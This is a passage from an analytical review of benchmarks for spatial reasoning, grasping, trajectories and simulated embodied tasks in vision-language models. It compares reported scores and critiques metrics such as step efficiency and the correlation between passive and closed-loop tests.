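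The September result suggests a much larger jump. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six general models on 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, scored 89.6 for 3D and multi-view reasoning, while the other five scored between 66.8 and 77.2. The study uses MMSI-Bench but reports averages over groups of benchmarks. If MMSI-Bench was one of four equally weighted tests in this average, GPT-6 Astra must have scored at least 58% on it, because its scores on the other three can't exceed 100%. VSI-Bench is probably part of the study's average for video understanding, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 74.3, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.6 and people scored 82.6.

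General models have improved less at measurement. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra's error was about 1.4 times that of a specialist model in estimating depth, and about 2.3 times in reconstructing a scene from several views. It scored 73.8 at finding a described object in a 3D scene, compared with 46.5 for an older general model and 95.0 for people.

*Ropedia Xperience 2* (November 2026) found an even sharper contrast within one set of 500 questions about 20 new scenes. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.6% of the questions on height and 92.8% of those on relative position, but only 27.4% of those on distance, and scored 71.8% overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than a year older, scored 33.3% on distance and 74.2% overall. With about 84 questions per type, differences of this size between the models could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the newer model is better at judging distance.

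### Where the gains come from

A higher score could come from better perception, training on similar questions or longer reasoning. The evidence is best for training on similar questions, because researchers can compare a model before and after that training. The table shows how many points four models trained this way gained over their starting models on each version of the test, calculated from the averages in *ReVSI*.

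| Model | Gain on VSI-Bench | Gain on ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| VST-7B | 32.6 | 13.8 |
| VLM-3R-7B | 24.6 | 19.3 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B | 23.2 | 17.2 |
| SpaceR-7B | 5.8 | −3.4 |

Three of the four models keep more than a third of their gain, so training did more than teach them to exploit the faults of VSI-Bench. But some of the remaining gain does not reflect better perception. VLM-3R's starting model, LLaVA-Video, scored only 1.5% on absolute distance in ReVSI, far below the 40.1% for a constant answer, so it can't have been giving sensible numbers. Training raised this score to 61.6%, which accounts for almost nine of the 19.3 points VLM-3R gained. Much of that improvement probably came from learning what distances are plausible in a room.

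More training of the same kind may not help much. When Spatial-MLLM's training data was increased from 135,000 to 820,000 examples, its ReVSI score rose from 40.5 to 40.9. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Models trained on about eight million examples covering several spatial abilities did better than other open models on five tests, and better than GPT-5 at taking another viewpoint. Models trained on broader data should be less able to rely on the patterns of a single template, but two of the five tests, VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench, don't include numerical estimates of outdoor distances.

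Some researchers now leave out models whose training data is too close to the test. *SpatialDuet* (2026) excludes a model that scored 91.2% on another spatial test, CV-Bench, because its developers had made training questions with similar templates. Outsiders can't judge whether to exclude GPT-6 Astra or Gemini on these grounds because they don't know what data those models were trained on.

Longer reasoning used to help very little. On VSI-Bench in 2024, telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step lowered its average by about four points, with the largest losses on object and room size. On MMSI-Bench in 2025, turning on the reasoning mode raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 36.9% to 37.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 28.7% to 30.2%. By September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra to the level of the reference scores in 2D spatial reasoning and in drawing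 3D boxes around objects. The extra effort cost up to 13 times as much, sometimes for a small improvement. They compared effort levels within one model, so the benefit comes from reasoning, but they didn't publish the same comparison for questions that involve several views.

Perception and reasoning are also hard to separate when a test reports only final answers. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) scores a model's description of the scene as well as its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash described where things were about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was 11 points worse at answering questions, so those two models differ in how they use the layout. In the OpenBench experiment, models failed on distances until they were given the coordinates, which suggests that perception was the problem there. These results are consistent because a model needs only a rough layout to work out that a door is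 to the left of a fridge, but it can't reason its way to a correct distance in metres if it has misjudged the scale.

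## Testing the perception that grasping and movement require

"The cup is left of the kettle" may be enough to identify a cup, but it doesn't tell a robot where its hand should close. The robot also has to choose a part of the cup to hold, work out where that part is in metres and reach it without hitting the kettle. Tests of this kind of perception ask for three things:

- An affordance is a part of an object that permits an action, such as a handle for lifting. Some tests also ask for the direction of the action, such as the way a drawer slides.
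- A grasp point is the position where the gripper should close.
- A trajectory is the path that the gripper or the held object should follow, usually given as a list of points.

Testers compare each answer with a reference. In a photograph, a point usually counts as correct if it falls inside a region that people have marked. *PointArena* (2025) uses this rule for 982 tasks, such as finding the handle used for pouring. If the model draws a region, testers compute intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the drawn and marked regions divided by the total area they cover. In 3D, they measure the distance between the predicted and reference points. For directions, they use the cosine of the angle between the predicted and reference directions, so an answer that is 30 degrees off gets 0.87 out of 1.

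For paths, a common measure is the Hausdorff distance. The tester takes every point on either path, finds the distance to the nearest point on the other path, and keeps the largest of these distances:

H(A, B) = max(max_a min_b ‖a − b‖, max_b min_a ‖a − b‖).

Suppose a cup must move 40 cm sideways, and a kettle 15 cm tall stands in the way. Written as (sideways position, height) in centimetres, the reference path is (0, 0), (0, 20), (40, 20), (40, 0). One model drags the cup straight through the kettle, along (0, 0), (20, 0), (40, 0). Another lifts it to 40 cm instead of 20. Both paths have a Hausdorff distance of 20 cm from the reference path, but only the second clears the kettle.

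### A correct point and a failed grasp

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels is pointed at a cup 80 cm away. The model picks a point 90 pixels to the right of the image centre, just inside the marked region of the cup's handle, so the test counts the answer as correct.

A pixel gives only a line of sight, so locating a point also requires its depth Z. If a handle appears 90 pixels to the side of the image centre and the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, its sideways distance is 90 × Z / 600, which is 12 cm at the true depth of 80 cm. Each pixel covers about 1.3 mm at that depth, so a handle 1 cm thick is only seven or eight pixels wide. Near the handle's edge, a depth sensor can easily return the distance to the wall behind, say 100 cm. The robot would then reach 20 cm too far and 15 cm to the side instead of 12 cm, and its gripper would miss the handle.

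The grasp can fail even with the right depth. The gripper's two fingers have to close across the handle, and if they arrive turned by 90 degrees they may hit it instead. If the grasp point is on the body of the cup, a gripper that opens to 8.5 cm can't hold a cup 9 cm wide. A full cup of 0.6 kg, held 6 cm from its centre of mass, puts a torque of 0.6 × 9.8 × 0.06, or about 0.35 newton-metres, on the grip. Weak or slippery fingers would let it tip and spill.

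Other software often supplies the missing information. In *RoboPoint* (2024), the model returns points on an image, and the system converts them to 3D and adds an offset to get the gripper's pose. The same point could succeed on one robot and fail on another. Even precise positioning doesn't guarantee a grasp. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated gripper that came within 2.8 mm of the model's requested position above a ball, but four later checks found that it wasn't holding the ball.

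### Embodied3DBench

The broadest test of these abilities comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied3DBench*. It has more than 21,000 questions about simulated tabletop scenes, in six categories and 12 subcategories. One group of categories covers the structure of the scene:

- grounding, where the model locates an object or part with a point or a box
- spatial relations, which include directions and distances
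- correspondence, where the model finds a point from one image in a second image, or answers that it isn't visible there.

The other group, interaction-oriented perception, consists of affordances, grasp points and trajectories.

The simulator supplies exact positions for the reference answers, and people checked the questions. The reference grasp point is where the gripper was when the simulated robot closed it. Each grasp question therefore has only one reference point, although a person could lift a cup by its rim or its handle. The grasp score uses only the distance between points, so it ignores the approach angle. The team also removed views where at least 30% of the object was hidden, which would exclude many cases like the cup behind the kettle.

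The team converted metres, angles and IoU to a scale from 0 to 100 with formulas such as 100 × e^(−αx), where x is the error and α is a setting chosen for each task. An error of 10 cm would score 82 if α were 2 per metre, but 37 if α were 10 per metre. Scores for different tasks are therefore not directly comparable, but each can be compared with the human score for the same task. The table gives the 3D scores, along with those of the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B before and after extra training.

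| Task | Average of 13 models | GPT-5 | People | Qwen3-VL-4B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 20.8 | 31.7 | 46.6 | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Correspondence | 29.4 | 29.2 | 66.1 | 42.1 | 68.4 |
| Spatial relations | 65.1 | 77.7 | 72.7 | 65.2 | 78.1 |
| Affordance | 35.8 | 53.1 | 42.7 | 28.5 | 72.1 |
| Trajectory | 25.7 | 38.0 | 68.6 | 44.5 | 65.5 |
| Grasp point | 39.7 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 39.4 | 89.3 |
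| Average | 36.1 | 47.8 | 61.2 | 40.1 | 72.5 |

Models seem to have trouble giving exact positions, whether or not the question is about an action. This description is simpler and fits the results better than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models are fairly good at relating objects and that interaction-oriented perception is the main bottleneck. The models do score much higher on relations than on any of the three interaction tasks, but their lowest average is for grounding, which belongs to the structural group, and they are also far behind people on correspondence.

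Even the score for relations is less impressive than it looks. Two of its three parts are distances in metres, and on a tabletop most reasonable guesses are only slightly wrong. The third part is direction, such as whether the book is to the left or right of the toy. GPT-5 got 88.7% of these right, but the 13 models averaged 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42.9%, less than the 50% that guessing between two options would give.

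Four models beat people on 3D affordances, where the answer is a position or direction given as three numbers, a format people rarely have to use. When the answer was a location on the image instead, people scored 69.4 and GPT-5 scored 66.1.

The team also sorted GPT-5's errors. In 36.3% of them, the model matched the instruction to the wrong object or part. Another 28.6% were inaccurate 3D measurements, and 19.8% were inaccurate positions on the image. Giving GPT-5 extra views of the scene and asking it to reason step by step raised its scores on six 3D tasks by only 0.2 to 2.7 points.

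### What the extra training taught

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 1.3 million synthetic question-answer pairs, which raised its 3D average from 40.1 to 72.5, well above the human score. On grasp points, the 3D score rose from 39.4 to 89.3, while the 2D score, where the answer is a pixel, rose only from 84.9 to 89.0. On correspondence, the 3D score rose by 26 points and the 2D score by about one. For these two tasks, the model mainly learned to convert a place in the picture into a position in metres, since it hardly improved at finding the place. Training also raised the 2D grounding score from 49.6 to 78.1, so the gain wasn't only in the conversion.

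The model could be converting to metres by judging depth, but it could also have learned the usual camera distances, the sizes of the simulated objects and the expected form of the answer, because its training pairs came from the same pipeline as the test. None of that would help much with a different camera in a real kitchen. A small model now beats people, which suggests that familiarity with the pipeline explains a good part of the gain. A fairer test would use photographs from another camera, with objects that weren't in the training data.

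There is some reason to doubt that such training improves control. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that training on data like that in embodied-reasoning benchmarks can raise benchmark scores without improving the prediction of actions. Similarly, in the VLM4VLA experiments by Zhang and colleagues, extra training on spatial questions didn't improve robot control. The Embodied3DBench team compared two models as the basis for a robot controller in the LIBERO simulator, and the one with the higher benchmark score learned faster and succeeded more often. But they used the original Qwen3-VL-4B, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the 1.3 million pairs helps.

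### Newer models on points, regions and paths

Most of the models tested in Embodied3DBench date from 2025. Huang and colleagues tested newer ones in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On 70 images, the models had to mark where to touch an object for a given action. Opus 5.5 did best, with 61.1% of its marks inside the correct region, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were within two percentage points of it.

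Results depended heavily on the kind of picture. On close views of tools, 94% of Gemini 4 Argon's boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference box, compared with 24% and 32% on two sets of everyday scenes. Even when the model's box was good, its point could be wrong. For a pair of scissors, the box overlapped well with the part to hold, but the point missed that part in four of five attempts.

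Huang and colleagues also asked models for paths in 56 scenes. GPT-6 Astra's paths started and ended in the right regions of the image in 35 scenes, but in 21 of those, the start or end was off by more than the allowed 20 cm in 3D. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, produced a path with the correct start and end and no collision in 42.9% of scenes.

### Question sets for robots

Other tests have questions about a robot's situation but don't require exact coordinates. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering), a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, actions, trajectories, the state of a task and scenes from several views. In a hypothetical example, the model must choose which of four arrows in a picture leads a gripper to a cup's handle. This is much easier than producing a path, because one of the arrows already shows the correct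 path.

*Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) describes RoboSpatial as a set of questions about single photographs of homes. Some are yes-or-no questions about how objects are arranged or whether an object would fit in a certain place. Others require the model to mark points in free space, for example where a robot could put down a cup.

The same model can score very differently on these formats. *LightNav-0* (2026) lists Molmo2-ER, an open model trained for robotics, at 73.4 on RoboSpatial's questions but 32.0 on its pointing task. Some of that gap comes from guessing, which works much better on yes-or-no questions than on pointing. Huang and colleagues found an even larger gap for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. It got 92% of 20 yes-or-no questions from RoboSpatial right, level with Opus 5.5, but only 6.3% of the points it chose for touching objects were in the correct region. Each of the 20 questions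 is worth five percentage points, but the small sample can't explain such a large difference.

*RoboPIN* (2026) reports ERQA scores of 54.5 for GPT-5 and 55.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and RoboSpatial scores of 54.1 and 59.9, respectively. The latest report from ERQA's developers is Hansen and Xu's July 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics ER 2. They report that it had the highest ERQA accuracy in their comparison, but they don't state the score in the text.

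Developers often report averages over many tests instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* reports that its model averages 62.8 over 15 tests and GPT-5 averages 60.6. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that Molmo2-ER averages 63.8 over 13 tests, 2.5 points above Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each developer's model ranks first in its own comparison. On ERQA alone, however, Molmo2-ER scores 46.8, well below the score *RoboPIN* reports for GPT-5.

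### Judging distances from the air

A drone needs to know how far away a building is and whether it can fly over it. *Open3DVQA* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains about 9,000 questions based on the views from a virtual drone flown through a simulated city. The questions cover 173 objects, including their sizes, their positions relative to each other and their distances from the drone.

GPT-4o succeeded on 58.7% of the questions that compare objects, such as which of two buildings is taller, but only 15.3% of those that require a number. Fine-tuning raised the open model Qwen2-VL-7B from 46.9% to 72.8% on comparisons and from 5.1% to 34.1% on numbers. Its success rate for vertical distances rose from 3.1% to 31.2%, but its average error was still about twice the true distance, which is too large for a drone to safely rely on its estimates to clear a roof.

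Judging by the percentages, most numerical categories seem to have had only 32 test questions, so small differences mean little. The gain is also open to the same doubt as the gain in Embodied3DBench, because the training data came from simulated scenes and question templates like those in the test.

### Evidence from physical robots

*ManipBench* (Zhao, Raval and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison between scores on questions and success on a real robot. It has 12,617 multiple-choice questions about where to grasp an object and how to move it. Most show a picture with candidate points and a grid drawn on it. On real robot scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right combination of grasp point and movement from four options 87% to 92% of the time, close to the human range of 88% to 99%. When it had to choose the grasp point and then the destination, it got both right only 36% to 45%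 of the time, compared with 64% to 94% for people.

The team then had eight models choose points for a robot arm in seven new tasks, with three attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts and the weakest model in 2. The correlation between benchmark scores and success was 0.889, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. One model's total doesn't match its results for the separate tasks (8 successes instead of 11), so the correlation may be slightly off.

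This is good evidence that the questions can separate strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that they can separate models of similar quality, since o1 and GPT-4o differed by only one success. The models also chose among points that software had already placed on the objects, with a depth camera to help locate them. On the hardest task, which involved moving fabric, the models together succeeded once in 24 attempts.

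*PointArena* also reports strong correlations across its stages, one of which uses a robot arm that picks up or puts down objects at the points a model chooses. In that stage too, a sensor supplies the depth. Neither result shows that ERQA or RoboSpatial scores would predict success equally well. There appears to be no comparison of Embodied3DBench scores with a physical robot's performance.

Real robots also fail after perception has succeeded. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), one part of the system highlights the user's object in the camera images, and a robot model then tries to manipulate that object. About 51 of 160 attempts on a physical arm failed. In roughly 25 of those, the system had highlighted the right object in every relevant view, so better grounding alone would probably not have prevented these failures.

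## Testing agents that must look and act in simulated worlds

Most of the tests so far were passive. In closed-loop tests, each action changes the next view. Researchers run most of these in simulators because robots are slow and easy to damage.

### One task, step by step

Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialWorld*, built a broad test of this kind, which they released in June. In one task, someone in a simulated kitchen says that the lettuce is rotten and asks the model to throw it away. The test then goes like this:

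1. The model receives the request and one colour picture of what the agent sees from where it stands. It gets no depth measurements, map or list of objects.
2. It replies with one action in text, such as moving forward half a metre, turning left or picking up the lettuce.
3. The simulator carries out the action and returns a new picture.
4. The model keeps choosing actions until it declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps.
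5. A program checks the final state of the kitchen. The model passes if the lettuce is in the bin, whatever route it took.

People solved every task first. If a person's solution has g actions, the model may take up to 2g + 10, so a 12-action solution gives the model a limit of 34.

An interactive task like this tests abilities that a passive test can't. If the lettuce isn't in the first picture, the model has to choose whether to turn round or open the fridge. Once it has the lettuce, it has to remember where the bin was, with access to only the last 30 turns. If it walks into the table, it has to detect the collision and go round. M3DBench didn't test these abilities because nobody carried out its written plans.

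But a failure is harder to interpret, because it can also come from poor planning, a badly written command or the limit on steps. Huang and colleagues had ten models control a simulated robot arm in Calvin by writing short programs. Qwen-Max's programs failed in 103 of 200 rounds, 95 of them because of syntax errors, which have nothing to do with spatial understanding. Bad code was rarely the only problem, though. Across all models, 65 runs had code errors, and 62 of these later ran code without errors, but only three of those 62 completed the task. Attempts can also end early, as when Gemini 4 Argon used up its token allowance 37.5 minutes into a 180-minute task with a toolbox.

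One way to separate these causes is to give the model part of the solution. *GeoMind* (2026) does this with π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm directly. Naming the target object and marking it in the picture raised the model's success rate from 11.3% to 39.2%. Many failures therefore came from failing to identify which object to move, but most attempts still failed even when the target was given.

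### What SpatialWorld found

SpatialWorld has 760 tasks in eight simulated environments. Gao and colleagues tested 15 models, none of them trained for these simulators. The table shows success rates for GPT-5, which did best overall, and for the best model in each environment.

| Environment | Tasks | GPT-5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR (hand-designed rooms) | 311 | 16.1% | Qwen-3.5, 16.7% |
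| ProcTHOR (computer-generated houses) | 127 | 0.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5.5% |
| VirtualHome (household routines) | 38 | 44.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50.0% |
| CARLA (city streets) | 80 | 6.2% | GPT-5, 6.2% |
| EmbodiedCity (flying through a city) | 53 | 11.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 17.0% |
| AI2-THOR and ProcTHOR with several agents | 46 | 34.8% | GPT-5, 34.8% |
| 3D games | 105 | 36.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39.0% |

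GPT-5's overall success rate was 17.4%, but that includes the games, such as mazes and a Rubik's cube. It completed 14.4% of the other tasks, which Gao and colleagues call physical. The game score isn't purely a success rate, because Snake gives partial credit and accounts for nearly half of GPT-5's total in the games.

GPT-5 completed 14.9% of daily household tasks, 16.9% of work and study tasks, 10.3% of physical entertainment tasks, 6.8% of travel tasks and 34.8% of tasks that require several agents to cooperate.

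Almost every model scored close to zero in ProcTHOR, although many of the tasks resemble those in AI2-THOR. The models' training data may have included AI2-THOR's rooms, since researchers have used them for years, but ProcTHOR's houses could also require longer routes. One of the paper's examples shows GPT-5 completing a ProcTHOR task in 97 steps, which isn't entirely consistent with its 0.0% in the results table.

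Success rates depended much more on the kind of action a task required than on its purpose. When a task only required changing an object, with little or no exploring, the models succeeded 50.2% of the time on average, and GPT-5 69.4%. When they also had to move through the scene, the average fell to 4.2%, and GPT-5's score to 12.1%. On tasks that only required reaching a place, the best result was 8.6%. Because the models averaged 6.7% across all physical tasks, those that only required changing an object can make up at most about 13% of the total. Tasks that combine moving and handling are also longer, so more can go wrong, but the low scores for movement alone suggest that getting to the right place is a large part of the difficulty.

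Gao and colleagues also compare indoor and outdoor results, and they take the Gemini models' success outdoors as a sign of strength in long-range navigation. But Gemini 3 Flash completed 12 of the 133 outdoor tasks and GPT-5 completed 11, so that conclusion rests on a difference of one task.

### Why the models failed

Gao and colleagues read through 100 failed attempts and found four types of failure:

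- The agent loses track of where it is.
- It tries to use an object that isn't in view.
- It ends the task too early.
- It repeats the same useless actions until the steps run out.

They don't say how common each type was, and one attempt can include several. In VirtualHome, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to pick up a phone and then a mouse. It acted as if it were already holding the phone, went to get the mouse, hit a wall and kept trying to walk forward.

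On 609 physical tasks with a single agent, GPT-5 completed 78 and the newer GPT-5.4 completed 40. In the logs that can be compared, GPT-5.4 declared success too early in 32.4% of its failures and gave up in another 48.5%, while GPT-5 ran out of steps in 63.6% of its failures. When the task was to turn on a laptop and check that it was on, GPT-5.4 stopped after two actions, while GPT-5 kept trying and succeeded after 18.

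This suggests that GPT-5 was ahead largely because it was more persistent, not because it understood space better. Telling the other models to keep checking before they stop might close part of the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't report trying this.

Changing the image resolution had little effect, while a wider field of view generally helped up to a point. Missing information about what lies to either side seems to be a bigger problem than missing detail. The main results are for a 60-degree field of view, so an agent has to turn several times to see a whole room.

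### Newer models in other simulators

The newest models in the SpatialWorld results are from early 2026. They don't include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, and there appear to be no later published scores. The 17.4% is therefore out of date as an estimate of what the best models can do.

Results from other simulators suggest that newer models would do much better. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 29 of 40 household tasks from two older benchmarks, ALFRED and ALFWorld, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 30. The three open models completed four to eight each. These tasks come with their own commands and helper functions, so the scores aren't comparable with SpatialWorld's.

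*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation in Minecraft copies of 30 real places, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. Each of the 180 tasks lists 2 to 12 stops to visit in order. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 23.9%. The models had a map marking the destinations, could write scripts to control their movements, and could take up to 500 steps. This is far more help than SpatialWorld gives, though the routes are also longer.

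Strong and weak models often differed in how they recovered. In the White House, Astra and DeepSeek went through the same doorway and reached the same blocked passage. Astra found a way round in 2.4 minutes, while DeepSeek spent 142.7 minutes going back through nearby rooms until it ran out of steps. Knowing the route isn't always enough. When Cao and colleagues drew the route on the ground as a green trail with arrows, DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 points, and the rate for GLM-5.3-Flash, another open model, didn't change.

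### Success and step efficiency

SpatialWorld reports two scores. The first is the success rate, the share of tasks whose final state passes the check. The second is step efficiency:

SE = (1/|S|) Σ nᵢ*/nᵢ,

where S is the set of tasks the model completed, nᵢ* is the number of steps in the human solution to task i, and nᵢ is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many steps as the person gets 0.5 for that task.

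Step efficiency is averaged only over completed tasks, so a model can score well by completing only easy ones. Suppose a test has two easy tasks that take a person two steps each and eight hard ones that take ten each. Agent A completes the easy tasks in two steps each and fails all the hard ones. Its success rate is 20% and its step efficiency is 1. Agent B does just as well on the easy tasks and also completes six of the hard ones, in 20 steps each. Its success rate is 80%, but its step efficiency is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 8, or about 0.63. Agent B is the better agent, but its efficiency score would have been perfect if it had failed all the hard tasks.

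Cao and colleagues avoid this by counting failed tasks as zero when they average route efficiency. Under the same rule, agent A would get 0.2 and agent B 0.5. For SpatialWorld, multiplying the two scores gives the equivalent figure.

| Model | Physical tasks completed | Step efficiency | With failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.4% | 0.587 | 0.085 |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 12.2% | 0.609 | 0.074 |
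| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.2% | 0.736 | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 0.745 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.9% | 0.866 | 0.042 |
| GLM-4.6V | 2.7% | 0.840 | 0.023 |

Ranking these models by step efficiency nearly reverses their order. The 16 multi-agent tasks that GPT-5 completed lowered its overall efficiency because they averaged only 0.146. Without them, the overall figure would be about 0.68.

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing efficiency between models with very different success rates. Comparing two models only on tasks that both completed would be even safer.

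### Hidden information and simulator-specific skill

Earlier closed-loop tests often gave agents more help or required more specialised skills. Gao and colleagues say that EmbodiedBench (2025) provides sensor data as well as pictures and requires low-level movements. If the data include distances, a model doesn't have to judge them from the picture, so success is weaker evidence of visual understanding. If the model fails, the unfamiliar controls may be the cause.

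ALFRED (2020) provides only pictures, but its tasks depend on the conventions of one simulator. In one ALFRED task that Huang and colleagues ran, the model had to clean some soap and put it in the bath. DeepSeek failed because it put the soap in the object called "Bathtub" and the check required "BathtubBasin", though most people would say the soap was in the bath either way. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then noticed and moved the soap.

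SpatialWorld reduces both problems. The model sees only pictures, and "move" and "pick up" work in much the same way everywhere. But the model still needs some of this specialised knowledge, because it has to refer to objects by the simulator's exact names.

### AgentVQA

Running a simulator is slow, so Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) built *AgentVQA* to test the same skills with fixed questions. They turned examples from 23 existing datasets into 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with 200 each on websites and apps, first-person videos, games, robotics, and spatial planning. A question might show a phone screen and ask where to tap next, or show a robot and ask which path its arm should follow.

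Where a dataset had no answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three wrong ones. Other models then screened the questions, and people checked those that passed. Only about 22% of the original examples remained. A common fault was that two answers could be correct. For example, an app can be opened from its icon or from the list of all apps.

The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 58.5% correctly. It scored 62.5% on spatial planning and 52.5% on robotics. Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro explain its answers and then classify its own mistakes. They checked a sample of these classifications by hand. In spatial planning, 62% of the mistakes came from misjudging depth, distance or layout. Few came from misunderstanding the question.

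AgentVQA's "spatial planning" questions test less than their name suggests. They come from datasets about where things are in pictures, and the model never has to make a plan and follow it. AgentVQA also can't test whether a model recovers from mistakes, since a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question.

### Do passive scores predict closed-loop success?

Gupta and colleagues compared the rankings of 12 models on AgentVQA and SpatialWorld. The rank correlation between the spatial planning questions and SpatialWorld's physical tasks was 0.895, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is good evidence that the questions, which are easier to run than closed-loop tasks, can roughly rank models. It is weaker evidence that they measure the skills closed-loop tasks need, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Correlating SpatialWorld with a general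 test such as MMMU-Pro would be a useful control, but Gupta and colleagues compare MMMU-Pro only with AgentVQA.

Three other studies gave the same models both kinds of test. The first, *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), introduced ActSpace-Bench, which uses real photographs of 72 scanned indoor scenes. The model moves from photograph to photograph for up to 40 steps and then answers questions about distances and directions. For comparison, it answers the same questions from 40 random photographs and, separately, from the shortest route that shows all the relevant objects.

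The second, *SpatialAct* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can repair faulty layouts, such as a room where two pieces of furniture overlap. The model moves, rotates or resizes objects and sees the new layout after each round. In a simpler version, the model only has to find one fault and choose the right correction.

The third is Huang and colleagues' comparison, which includes answering fixed spatial questions, marking the part of an object to use, planning, and controlling simulated robots. The table shows the rank correlations. The papers report only the first, and the others are calculated from their published scores.

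| Passive test | Closed-loop test | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVQA, spatial planning | SpatialWorld, physical tasks | 12 | 0.90 |
| ActSpace-Bench, random photographs | The same questions, own exploration | 20 | 0.82 |
| The same, closed models only | The same | 6 | 0.66 |
| SpatialAct, one correction | SpatialAct, whole layout repaired | 7 | 0.85 |
| Huang and colleagues, spatial questions | Planning tasks | 10 | 0.82 |
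| Huang and colleagues, spatial questions | Robot control | 10 | 0.50 |
| Huang and colleagues, marking regions | Robot control | 10 | 0.81 |

For ActSpace-Bench, the figure leaves out three models with many cut-off responses. Passive and active performance have a correlation of 0.82, so the paper's conclusion that passive performance "does not predict active performance" is too strong. Passive scores separate strong models from weak ones, but they are much less reliable for choosing between good models, which is what a robot developer would normally want to do.

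GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 76.9% and 76.4% with random photographs, but when they explored for themselves, Terra scored 55.1% and Opus 74.0%. Terra's main problem was memory. The test keeps only the first photograph and the last eight in view, and Terra could place 91.4% of the objects it had seen in those photographs but only 14.6% of the objects in photographs no longer in view. Some of Terra's drop therefore comes from the test's limit on images, although a robot that works all day would also have to discard most of what it sees.

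Most weaker models also explored badly. Of the 17 open and specialised models, 12 saw all the relevant objects significantly less often than a random walk of the same length, because they turned on the spot or went back and forth between a few views. A passive test can't detect this, because the model doesn't choose where to look.

One model, Qwen-Max, accounts for much of the low correlation for robot control in Huang and colleagues' results. It came third of ten on the spatial questions, with 68.9%, but last in robot control, with 9.3%. Without it, the correlation would rise from 0.50 to 0.82. With so few models, the difference in how well spatial questions and marking regions predict performance could easily be due to chance, though it makes sense that a test closer to the action would predict better.

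Closed-loop rankings can also depend on how many tasks come from each simulator. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon in robot control by 47.8% to 44.0%, but Gemini would have led by 47.4% to 44.5% if every simulator had counted equally. A passive test can't match a closed-loop ranking perfectly when the ranking depends on the mix of tasks.

Even a high rank correlation does not measure how often a model will succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.0% of AgentVQA's spatial planning questions correctly but completed only 9.2% of SpatialWorld's physical tasks. In SpatialAct, it chose the right correction 72.1% of the time but fully repaired only 20.6% of the layouts. Part of this gap arises because a full repair can require several correct choices. If a layout needed five independent corrections and the model got each one right 72.1% of the time, it would fully repair the layout 19% of the time. But Gemini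 removed only 41.1% of the faults, so it also did worse at individual corrections when it had to keep track of its own changes.

People fully repaired 76.3% of the layouts. They could drag objects with a mouse and look at the scene from any side, while the models typed commands and saw two fixed views. Part of the gap between people and models therefore comes from the tools.

### The limits of simulators

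SpatialWorld replaces most physical control with single commands. An agent can use "Pick up the bowl" without choosing a grip, so the tasks leave out the slipping and tipping that make real grasping hard. In CARLA, one command moves a car 4 or 10 metres along its route. A model that reaches the right street has therefore shown some ability to navigate, but not to steer or brake.

Gao and colleagues also simplify time by defining the test so that the world changes once per action, which gives a model unlimited time to reason about a junction. In Mine Odyssey, the game continues while the model reasons. This is closer to real driving, though hardly anything in those scenes requires a fast reaction.

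The final check can also be hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues included eight tasks in which a simulated person must sit down, and none of the ten models completed any of them. In seven of the eight, Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 cm of the seat and gave the command to sit. The check doesn't show which condition the model failed, so the cause could be a small error in position or a command that works differently from how the model used it.

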